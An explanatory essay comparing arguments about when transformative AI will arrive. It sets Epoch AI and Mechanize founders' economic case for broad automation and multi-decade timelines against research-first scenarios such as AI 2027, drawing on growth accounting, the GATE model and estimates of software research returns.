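# The Economic-Integration Case for Multi-Decade Transformative AI Timelines

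## The forecasts, their authors and the milestones they use

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Predictions of when it will arrive differ widely. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) wrote that, as of April 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus still allowed for more than a hundred. Erdil's own median forecast for full automation of remote work, the point at which AI can do every job that people can do through a computer, was about 20 years away, meaning he thought it as likely as not to happen by then. Most people would consider that date early, but it is late by the standards of the AI field.

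The argument behind the date is mostly economic. Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who all worked at the research institute Epoch AI at the time or had recently left, hold that AI will transform the world by doing ordinary work across many industries (broad automation). The output of that work pays for more chips, data and equipment, which make better AI possible. The three doubt the main rival view, that AI will automate AI research first and everything else will follow quickly. They think a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as other office jobs, and they expect research to stall if computing power doesn't grow along with it. Without an early burst of automated research, Erdil sees little reason for AI's economic impact to speed up beyond its present trend, and good reason to expect some slowing. Although they dispute the rival view's route and date, Barnett, Besiroglu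 and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, called explosive economic growth the likely result of automating labour completely. They also disagree with one another about the date. Barnett expects the big changes much sooner than Erdil does, and Besiroglu expects them somewhat sooner.

### The authors and their company

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies the trends driving AI and their likely effect on the economy. Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022 after doing research at MIT, where he found it hard to hire people or expand projects, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had met Erdil, then a computer science undergraduate in Ankara, in an online chat group for the forecasting site Metaculus, and later hired him. Barnett, who has a computer science degree from Berkeley, worked at Epoch on the likely effects of AI.

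On 17 April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced a company, Mechanize. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch by then and that Besiroglu and Erdil would stay for about another month. Mechanize sells reinforcement-learning environments to the leading AI laboratories. These are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug, and its grade serves as the reward that shapes its training. The company started with software engineering and says its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. In the announcement, Barnett and colleagues measured the market by the total wages paid worldwide, about $60 trillion a year, of which about $18 trillion goes to workers in the United States.

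The founders have a financial interest in part of the thesis. If most of AI's value lies in ordinary labour, then AI laboratories should be buying training material for ordinary labour, which Mechanize sells. The claim about broad automation is therefore also a sales pitch. The long timeline is a much worse sales pitch, since an investor would presumably prefer to hear that full automation is close. Erdil also held long timelines before the company existed, and defended even longer ones in a published dialogue of November 2023. The joint essay on broad automation, however, came out only weeks before the company was announced, and its authors may already have had the company in mind.

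The move lost them some goodwill. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, and Dyos quotes another critic who took the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on more capable AI. In August 2026, Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth over $1.5 billion. By 12 September Google had completed a deal for the company's talent, according to a Chinese-language account of later Business Insider reporting, 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), and Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from August.

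### The documents

The case appears in three essays and two long conversations, all from a period of about four months. The essays were published in Gradient Updates, a weekly Epoch newsletter that Erdil led and mostly wrote. Erdil (2024), in *Announcing Gradient Updates*, described its contents as less formal than a full-length paper. The essays do contain a good deal of rough estimation, and the authors often concede that the data are poor.

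The first essay, *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), dates from 27 December 2024. The paradox is the old observation that much of what people find easy is hard for machines, and the reverse. Erdil explained it by natural selection, which has had far longer to perfect perception and movement than mathematics. He used this explanation to list tasks that AI should take over relatively early. The list includes software engineering and the abstract-reasoning parts of AI research, which is a little surprising because much of the later argument concerns the difficulty of automating researchers.

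In March 2025 Erdil and Barnett criticised the heads of the leading laboratories in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI had each named research and development as a main channel, or the main one, through which AI would change the world. Erdil and Barnett responded with growth statistics and lists of the tasks researchers do. They called their alternative a "general automation explosion".

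The same month, Erdil and Barnett recorded a podcast about why they disagree on timelines. Barnett thought Erdil's were the most conservative at Epoch and his own were close to the most aggressive. The podcast is the best place to see how much dates can vary under the shared thesis, because the two had just signed the same essay and still differed by a factor of two or three.

In April, Erdil and Besiroglu gave a long interview to Patel, who argued the research-first case at length and disclosed that he was an investor in Mechanize. Then, on 26 April, Erdil published the essay on multi-decade timelines, which has the most explicit arithmetic of the five documents and is the source of the 20-year figure.

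### Milestones that people confuse

Much of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from people dating different events. Patel put the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades" over the opening of his interview. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people in all areas. But Erdil was asked about remote workers, and he answered "around 2045", which was two decades away.

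The least demanding milestone is a useful remote-work agent, a system that takes on many computer tasks and gets most of them right. When Patel asked about a "drop-in remote worker", Besiroglu replied that the answer depended on whether it had to do most things or literally everything. Erdil meant literally everything. He expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025 but didn't think this would matter much, since even a travel agent spends only a small part of the working day on bookings. Barnett suggested on the podcast that AI able to keep track of a long piece of work would be a very large change even if nothing else improved. Erdil agreed that it might easily bring in trillions of dollars a year, and both thought this would still fall short of explosive growth.

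Full automation of remote work is a far stricter test. It covers every job that someone could in principle do remotely, whether or not anyone does it that way now, so it is met only when the job that is hardest to automate has been automated. It doesn't require automating physical work such as plumbing, surgery, car repair or moving goods.

Two further milestones measure economic growth rather than AI abilities. The lower one, which Erdil proposed on the podcast, is output in the United States, or perhaps the world, growing faster than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. The higher one is explosive growth, which the authors usually put at 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, 14 years at 5%, and a little over two and a half years at 30%. No AI system can produce either result alone, because growth also depends on how fast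 people build power stations and factories, what the law permits, and whether people want the extra goods.

The software-only singularity is an acceleration of research. AI systems improve AI software, the better software lets more and cleverer AI researchers run on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software again, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Erdil's test for it is that algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few consecutive months, during which the world's stock of computing power no more than doubles. On the research-first view, this acceleration brings all the other milestones forward. Erdil thinks a software-only singularity is unlikely, but he finds a "broader economic singularity" quite plausible, in which chips and data grow along with research effort because the whole economy is growing. Someone can therefore reject the software-only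 singularity and still expect explosive growth.

Barnett's forecasts show why one person needs several dates. On the podcast he put his median for the capabilities sufficient for 30% annual growth at 10 to 15 years, or possibly less, and his median for the growth itself at 20 years or slightly more. The dates differ partly because he was only 70 to 80% sure that such growth would follow even if someone had a system as good as humans at everything and cheap enough to run. At his median date for the capability, the chance of explosive growth is therefore at most 40% (0.5 × 0.8). It reaches 50% only later, when the chance that the capability exists is between 63% and 71% (0.5 divided by 0.8 and by 0.7). Any delay between having the system and building the factories pushes the growth date back further. If he had been less than 50% sure that growth would follow, he would have had no median date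 for it, assuming nothing else could cause it.

### The vocabulary of compute

The disputes over these milestones repeatedly involve computing power, or compute. The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, an elementary step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures how much calculation a job took, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine or a brain can work. The authors write large numbers in powers of ten, so 1e15 is a one followed by fifteen zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Besiroglu told Patel that the compute used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, or one billion to ten billion times, since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

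Erdil's estimate for the human brain shows how the two measures are related. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons (1e14). Each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he counts each firing as roughly one operation, which gives 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP per second. A person lives for about a billion seconds (1e9) before the age of 30. Multiplying the rate by this time gives 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP as the compute that goes into "training" an adult. The hundredfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about the firing rate. Treating a firing as one operation is also a simplification, so the figures are only for rough comparison.

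The running speed corresponds to an AI model's inference compute, the computing power that runs a trained model, and the lifetime total corresponds to its training compute. A developer trains a model once, however many people go on to use it, but every task requires more inference compute. Inference compute therefore limits how many AI workers can be active at a given moment. It is often measured in H100 equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Erdil regards as similar in raw processing power to a human brain. By his figures, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4e21 FLOP per second at the end of 2024. At roughly 1e15 FLOP per second per H100, that is about four million H100 equivalents, compared with some eight billion human brains.

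The third kind is experiment compute, which people outside the field tend to overlook. Before a laboratory commits to a large training run, its researchers try out ideas on smaller ones, most of which never lead to a product. A better idea may reduce the compute required for a given level of ability, which is what "software progress" means in these debates. Besiroglu guessed that running a model with the abilities of the original GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, had become about a hundred times cheaper by April 2025. But researchers need chips to find such ideas. In a software-only singularity, the automated researchers would need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas, all from the same nearly fixed stock.

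## The case that broad automation drives the transformation

In their March 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett accepted that a technology that could do all research and development (R&D), and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. But they denied that research would be AI's most valuable use. They expected most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work at every stage, even after AI outperforms people at every relevant task. Their argument began with the sources of past growth in the United States.

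### Where American growth has come from

Economists divide growth in labour productivity, or output per hour of work, into parts. One part is capital deepening, which means giving each worker more or better equipment. Another is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. TFP rises with better management as well as better technology. Erdil and Barnett took their estimate of private research's contribution from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For public research, they used a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens, who credit it with a quarter of TFP growth.

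| United States, 1988–2022 | Percentage points a year | Share of labour productivity growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.9 | 100% |
| Capital deepening | about 0.95 | about half |
| TFP growth | 0.8 | 42% |
| – from private R&D | 0.2 | about 10% |
| – from public R&D | 0.2 | about 10% |
| – from everything else | 0.4 | about 21% |

All R&D together therefore accounts for half of TFP growth and about a fifth of labour productivity growth. "Everything else" includes better management, the spread of known techniques between firms, and learning by doing (getting better at making something by making a lot of it).

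The figure for private R&D counts only the benefits that spill over from the firm that paid for the research to other firms, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. It leaves out what the first firm earns from its own discovery. A separate bureau series, available in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, tracks the contribution of "R&D intensity" to labour productivity, and it rose by about 0.1% a year between 1988 and 2017. If that series captures the direct return, and if the two can be added, research explains about a quarter of productivity growth instead of a fifth. This wouldn't change the argument much. A more serious weakness is that the bureau assumes a rate of return to research (it has used 30% for private R&D), so the 0.2 points are not a direct measurement.

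Erdil and Barnett estimate that capital deepening contributes about five times as much to productivity growth as private R&D does, and they checked this estimate against spending. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on private R&D, which is also a ratio of five to one. This match is weak evidence because firms base their spending on what they expect to earn, and Erdil and Barnett hold that most of the benefit of research goes to someone else. Spending should therefore understate what research contributes, so the agreement between the two ratios is at least partly luck.

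Proponents of the broad-automation view reasonably argue that a firm capturing little of the value of its research has less reason to assign AI systems to research than to work that customers pay for directly.

Erdil and Barnett compared research with labour using the elasticity of output, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. For labour in the United States it is around 0.6. They put this at about five times the elasticity for R&D, which would therefore be roughly 0.12. They also considered a much more generous assumption, that research causes all growth in total factor productivity. Estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues then imply an elasticity for research of about 0.3, half that of labour. The country also spends about 20 times more on labour in general than on research labour, so Erdil and Barnett concluded that labour in general is the obvious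 thing to automate.

### Why growth speeds up when output can buy labour

A simple production function shows why they expect such large effects. Write output as

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.6 × F^0.1

where K is capital, L is labour, F is land and anything else that nobody can make more of, and A is TFP. The exponents are the elasticities. Erdil gave Patel the figures for labour and capital, and assigning the last 0.1 to land is an illustrative choice that makes the exponents add up to 1.

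In an economy where only people can work, doubling the capital stock raises output by just 23% (2^0.3 = 1.23). Each further doubling adds the same 23% but costs twice as much as the last, until all investment goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Growth then depends on increases in productivity (A) and population. Erdil thinks this is roughly today's situation, with human labour as the main bottleneck.

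If AI can do any job, investment can expand the labour supply by buying more chips and electricity. Doubling capital and labour together raises output by 87% (2^0.9). If land didn't matter at all, output would double, and returns to investment wouldn't diminish as the economy grew. Economists call this AK growth. The growth rate is then the share of output that people reinvest, times the yearly output per dollar of capital and AI labour, minus the share of that stock that wears out each year. If people reinvest 40%, a dollar of stock yields a dollar of output a year, and a tenth of the stock wears out, the economy grows by 30% a year. If a dollar of stock yields only 33 cents, it grows by about 3%. So full automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth, which also depends heavily on how cheap AI labour is.

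The nearest historical case is perhaps China, whose economy grew by 10% or more a year in its fastest period. Erdil told Patel that China had accumulated enormous amounts of capital without a comparable increase in its labour force. AI would increase capital and labour at once, so he and Besiroglu expect faster growth.

AK growth is fast but steady. For growth to keep accelerating, A has to rise as well. A bigger economy raises A because it can pay for more research and gets more practice at making things. Adding the implied research elasticity of 0.12 to the exponents for capital and labour gives a total of 1.02, or 1.2 with Bloom's figure. Above 1, doubling every input that people can produce more than doubles output, so each round of growth makes the next one faster. Below 1, growth eventually slows. The estimates are much too rough to tell 1.02 from 0.98. But in this illustration, research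 is the smallest of the three terms and still takes the total past the threshold, so the argument does not imply that research is unimportant. Erdil complained to Patel about this misreading. He thinks that research is necessary, that several other things matter more, and that "you need to scale everything at once".

Economists who study automated AI research have since added the reinvestment loop to their own models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, higher output pays for more compute and data, which may relieve the bottlenecks that would otherwise stop AI from improving itself.

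### The GATE model

Epoch AI turned the mechanism into a full simulation in *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025). Its documentation credits Erdil with starting the project and building the prototype, and Besiroglu with coordinating it. Barnett helped with the writing and with choosing parameters.

The first of the model's three parts converts spending on chips, chip design and software research into "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. The research has diminishing returns, and expanding the stock of chips quickly costs extra.

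The second part converts effective compute into automation. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at its starting level until the largest training run comes within a chosen number of orders of magnitude of the compute needed for full automation. After that, every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of percentage points. If AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and the chosen number is six, each tenfold increase adds 15 points. Compute that isn't used for training powers "digital workers", which perform the tasks that AI has learned to do.

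In the third part, people, digital workers, capital and natural resources produce output, and some of that output goes back into AI. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker, decides how much, dividing output between consumption and investment to give a typical household the best possible consumption over time.

Tasks in GATE are complements, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automating the others, which economists call a Baumol effect. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. At that setting, if AI supplies unlimited labour for 30% of tasks and all the workers who did them move to the other 70%, the economy's effective labour rises by a factor of only 2.5. With an elasticity of output to labour of 0.6 and no change in capital, output rises by about 72%, or by about 39% if none of the displaced workers can move. These figures are upper limits,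 but a 72% rise over three years is about 20% a year. Partial automation can therefore cause a large burst of growth, though the burst ends unless AI learns to do more tasks.

This helps to explain the main result. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that in the default run growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Reaching 30% growth takes automation of about 50 to 70%. They then switched on three features that should slow things down:

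- AI developers fail to capture most of the benefit of their research and so invest less in it.
- Investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose a task to AI never move to another one.

Even with all three, the economy grew by 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, and growth became explosive around full automation.

Some of the outputs are hard to believe as forecasts. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, by the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, puts the chance at around one in a thousand. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Adding the first two brakes lowers this to around 15%, still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho took the gap as some evidence that the world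 was investing too little, but conceded that the model might be wrong in ways that investors can see. Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional on the assumptions and considers the general dynamics more trustworthy than the numbers.

Benzell and Fradkin also objected to GATE's structure. The model uses a single elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, and Benzell wondered how anyone would estimate it for trimming a hedge and driving a bus. He also thought the link between compute and automation had little justification. Fradkin pointed out that automating a task may barely raise productivity. Software now transcribes their podcast, for example, but without it they would probably have no transcript.

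Some of the limits that Epoch AI acknowledges make the model too optimistic. It leaves out data, and it assumes that AI without a body can replace a person at any task, even tasks that would need a robot. But the largest omission makes the model more conservative. It holds total factor productivity constant, and the planner can buy software research only with output, because AI can't do research in the model.

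GATE shows that reinvested output from ordinary work could be enough for explosive growth in a fairly standard economic model that includes Baumol effects. It can't show whether this channel matters more than automated research, because the model leaves automated research out.

### A "horsepower explosion"

Besiroglu told Patel that calling the coming change an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power increased enormously, but agriculture, transport, law and finance changed at the same time, people moved to cities, and each change supported the others. He expects very capable AI to likewise be one of many connected changes.

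Erdil's example was the light bulb. The idea of heating something until it glows is simple, but Edison spent much of his time testing filaments. Even when he had a good one, hardly any homes had electricity, so somebody had to build power stations and run cables to the houses. Besiroglu made a similar point about solar panels. Twenty years ago, nobody had a design for today's panel ready to manufacture. Manufacturers found the improvements by building panels, and better materials from other industries helped.

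Patel suggested that the transformation might still be narrow. AI could build a "Shenzhen" of robot factories in the desert, which would build more robot factories while the rest of the economy carried on as before. Erdil found this much more plausible than a software-only singularity because it involves physical growth, and he agreed that such a loop could in principle be far smaller than the world economy. But he doubted that it would be efficient, because chipmaking draws on suppliers from all over the world and the developers would give up the data that comes from wide use. His argument for broad automation is therefore partly about efficiency, and it would weaken if AI could learn new skills without that data.

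In their essay, Erdil and Barnett describe a "general automation explosion", in which AI gradually learns more tasks over several years or decades, mainly because developers build more computing infrastructure. Firms use AI for whatever it can do, and successive waves of automation displace workers. Erdil and Barnett expect this to happen before explosive growth or a burst of medical progress, because fully automating research takes such a wide range of abilities that AI will be able to do many more routine jobs first. They call the effects "diffuse and salient", meaning that they appear in many industries and are obvious to everyone.

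If disruptive waves of job loss come first, we can't assume that the public will think about AI on the eve of transformation as it did in 2025. Erdil and Barnett expect opinion to have shifted profoundly by then. In a research-first scenario, the public might have much less warning, since the decisive work would happen inside a few laboratories.

### What research would be worth if it were cheap

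Barnett linked *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the discussion site LessWrong in April 2025, where a commenter asked how broad automation could be worth more than curing all disease and ending ageing. Barnett replied that the essay's claim was about explicit R&D, not technological progress as a whole, which also depends on infrastructure, tools and the labour of people who build and distribute inventions. He then restated the thesis in terms of elasticities, saying that automating R&D alone would raise output significantly less than automating labour everywhere else.

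This claim is clearer than the original, but it depends on what counts as R&D. Patel asked about engineers at a chip factory who find ways to improve the yield. He would call that research, while Erdil and Barnett might count it as learning by doing. If AI takes over that kind of work throughout industry, the two sides could describe the same events and still disagree about who was right.

Another commenter argued that past data understate the importance of research because it has been limited by human scientists, who take decades to train, can hold only a few things in mind at once and manage a few hours of hard thinking a day. The objection has some force against the growth accounting, because an input's contribution to past growth depends on how fast the input grew as well as on its elasticity. An elasticity of 0.12 yields 0.4 points a year if research effort grows by 3.3% a year, and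 three times as much if it grows by 10%. The same is true of labour, though, and Erdil and Barnett didn't base their case for automating labour on how much extra workers had raised productivity. They relied on the elasticity, as Barnett does in his restatement, so the thesis doesn't really rest on shares of past growth.

The elasticities also have a consequence that Erdil and Barnett didn't draw. They compare equal percentage increases, but research uses only about a twentieth as much labour as the economy as a whole. An AI workforce equal to 5% of the human one would increase ordinary labour by 5%, or roughly double the number of researchers. Here is the resulting rise in output for AI workforces of different sizes, assuming that each AI worker can replace one person:

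| AI workers, relative to the human workforce | All in ordinary work | All in research, elasticity 0.12 | All in research, elasticity 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 100% | 52% | 44% | 149% |
| 400% | 163% | 69% | 274% |

With the lower research elasticity, AI workers add more to output as researchers than in other work until the AI workforce reaches about three-quarters the size of the human one. With the higher elasticity, this remains true until there are 18 AI workers for every person. So Barnett can be right that automating all labour is worth more than automating all research, even though the first AI workers would add more to output as researchers.

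The calculation overstates the case for research in some ways. Research takes years to produce benefits, whereas an extra accountant is useful immediately. The research elasticities cover laboratories and equipment as well as staff, and nobody knows whether they hold for increases of twentyfold or more. In AI research, a shortage of compute for experiments might severely reduce the gains. Even so, the calculation makes it hard to conclude that AI should be used for ordinary labour first just because labour has the larger elasticity.

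Private incentives are a better reason to expect that order. A company renting out AI workers will send them wherever customers pay most, and customers won't pay for benefits that go to their competitors. But this applies less to AI laboratories than to most firms. A laboratory that improves its own software doesn't have to find a customer, can use the improvement immediately across all its products, and presumably keeps much of the gain until rivals catch up.

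Even if broad automation did more for growth and consumer welfare, automating research on AI, chips, cyber operations and weapons might add more to a country's power. Competing states could therefore automate research first.

The essay contrasts software research with automation of the whole economy, but it omits the routes in between. AI could improve chip design or take over chip manufacture without waiting for every other industry. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought estimated the odds that each of three feedback loops would be enough by itself to sustain accelerating AI progress. It gave about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production is the loop closest to Erdil and Barnett's view, and it got the highest odds even though Forethought's writers take the research-first route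 seriously.

### Where the value lies, and when

Erdil and Barnett's claim about value is compatible with very different dates, since their own forecasts differ widely. GATE doesn't point to a late date either. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, reported that even on conservative assumptions the world could within two decades assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks, and the default run is much faster.

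The claim that broad automation will produce most of AI's economic value could be true even if AI research is automated first. Suppose a laboratory automates its own research in 2028, uses the result to build a system that can do any remote job in 2029, and rents that system out to the rest of the economy. Nearly all the revenue would come from ordinary work, because that is where people earn most of the world's wages. But that revenue would have arrived much later without the automated research.

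In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combined a technological loop, in which progress in one field of research helps the others, with an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of tasks in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. That result shouldn't count as a forecast, but the model does include the economic loop that Erdil and Barnett emphasise, and that loop makes the automation of research more explosive.

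Erdil and Barnett also claim that AI must master most ordinary jobs before it can do a researcher's, and this claim matters more for timelines. If they are right, automated research can't bring forward the automation of those jobs. Their claim depends on how hard the jobs are and how far software can improve without more chips, not on research having produced only a fifth of productivity growth since 1988.

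## The case that AI research is automated first

Supporters of the research-first view expect AI to master an AI laboratory's work well before it masters most other jobs, and they think this could be enough to start very rapid progress. The best-known version of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the theory in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where they call a software-only singularity a "software intelligence explosion".

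### From coding to research

In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to automate most of its research, which then advances ten times as fast. This research produces Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and soon afterwards superintelligence.

The forecasts behind the story divide this into milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines as a system that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the best human researcher's whole job. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives a 15% chance that the superhuman coder will already qualify as a superhuman AI researcher. If it doesn't, the median estimate is that human staff without AI would need four years of software work to get from the first milestone to the second, with an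 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years.

The forecast also assumes that superhuman coders make algorithms improve five times as fast. At that speed, four years of work takes less than ten months, and the speed keeps rising. Superhuman researchers then shorten the next step, all without any increase in training compute. Both the four years and the factor of five are judgements, since nobody has yet observed how a superhuman coder affects a laboratory's progress.

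### Why a laboratory might be enough

In the Forethought paper, the system that starts the loop only has to replace the remote research staff of the leading AI companies. It doesn't need customers, new factories, or knowledge of how to settle an insurance claim.

The laboratory could also run many automated researchers at once. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model can then run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that a cluster able to train a leading model in early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. But the first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people,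 at least until better software reduced the compute each copy needed.

Critics often point to abilities that current AI lacks, such as learning continuously on the job or learning from as few examples as people do. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo accepted that human-level versions of both might be some way off, but doubted that automating AI research requires them. He suggested that much larger versions of current systems, trained in many more simulated workplaces and on much longer tasks, might automate all or almost all of it, and that the faster research would then soon supply whatever abilities were still missing.

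His argument still depends partly on broad automation. He suggested that learning from all the agents already at work in the world might make up for AI's need for so many examples, which is close to Erdil's point about the value of data from wide use. Mechanize sells the kind of simulated workplaces he has in mind, so it may be helping to automate AI research first, a sequence its founders doubt.

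### When the loop accelerates

Better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, but finding it uses up the easier ideas. Eth and Davidson use an example to show how these effects compete. At first, the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and doubling the software's efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows.

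Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The model then fits infinitely many doublings into eight months, which can't happen in reality, but progress does speed up as long as each doubling requires less than twice as much work as the last.

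Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* expresses the same condition with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the return to extra effort at a given moment. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is lower, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

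Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c, effort equals c × A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and continues at a constant exponential rate when r equals 1.

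For a case above the threshold, take λ = 1 and β = 1/3, so that r = 3. When software doubles in efficiency, research effort also doubles, while ideas become 1.26 times harder to find (2^(1/3)). Progress is therefore 1.59 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 63% as long. For a case below it, keep λ = 1 and raise β to 1.43, which makes r = 0.7. Ideas now become 2.7 times harder with each doubling. The extra researchers can't keep up, and the next doubling takes 35% longer. If the first doubling takes a month, as Eth and Davidson assume in their illustrations, the times are as follows:

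| Doubling | Days if r = 0.7 | Days if r = 1 | Days if r = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| 3rd | 55 | 30 | 12 |
| 4th | 74 | 30 | 7.6 |
| 5th | 100 | 30 | 4.8 |
| Total for a 32-fold improvement | 300 | 150 | 73 |

Even the slowing case produces a 32-fold improvement in ten months, so an r below 1 doesn't rule out very rapid progress within a year. But that timing depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and guess that fully automating research might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling still took six months, the same improvement would take five years at r = 0.7.

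Software can't improve forever on fixed hardware, so r must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should lie just above the level of the first automated researchers. They expect training those systems to take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden later modelled the process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, with separate assumptions for the initial speed-up, r, the distance to the limits and the losses from many researchers working in parallel.

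Training time could also slow AI progress, because a leading model may take months to train and each generation has to wait for the one before. Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. They think retraining would delay the explosion but not prevent it.

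### Estimates of r

The estimates that Eth and Davidson rely on come largely from two people who doubt their conclusion. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared improvements in five kinds of software with the research that went into them. The five included SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate resources within fixed constraints.

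| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.83 | about 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The chess interval is calculated from the published standard error of 0.15, assuming roughly normal errors. On that assumption, the chance that r is above 1 is only about 12% for chess, slightly over 50% for linear programming, and above 75% for each of the other three. Epoch AI called an r above 1 "very plausible" for software but gave most weight to chess, which has by far the best data. If chess gets half the weight and the other four share the rest equally, the overall chance is close to 50%, provided research effort is the only input.

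The quality of the data varies widely. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency for chess, but only one average rate of improvement for each of the other kinds of software. They compared that rate with the number of people publishing on the subject. For chess, they instead measured input by the number of tests of proposed changes to the program. These tests use computing power, so the chess result may be better evidence about the returns to experiments than about the returns to additional researchers.

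None of the five estimates exactly matches the loop. The equation requires the efficiency of running AI researchers, but the computer vision estimate measures how much compute it takes to train a model, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much data a model needs.

Taken at face value, the chess results imply a very mild slowdown. With λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last. A thousandfold improvement would take around 13 months if the first doubling took one month, or six and a half years if it took six months. This close to the threshold, the initial speed matters much more than whether the true value is above or below 1.

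Forethought's initial range for r is 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson raise the computer vision estimate because other improvements multiply its effect and because AI gains new abilities as well as efficiency. Each adjustment might double r, but both are educated guesses. They also cite an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, calculated by dividing 28% annual improvement by 7% annual growth in the workforce. That shortcut can be badly wrong. For chess, it gives 2.4, almost three times what Erdil and colleagues got from the full data.

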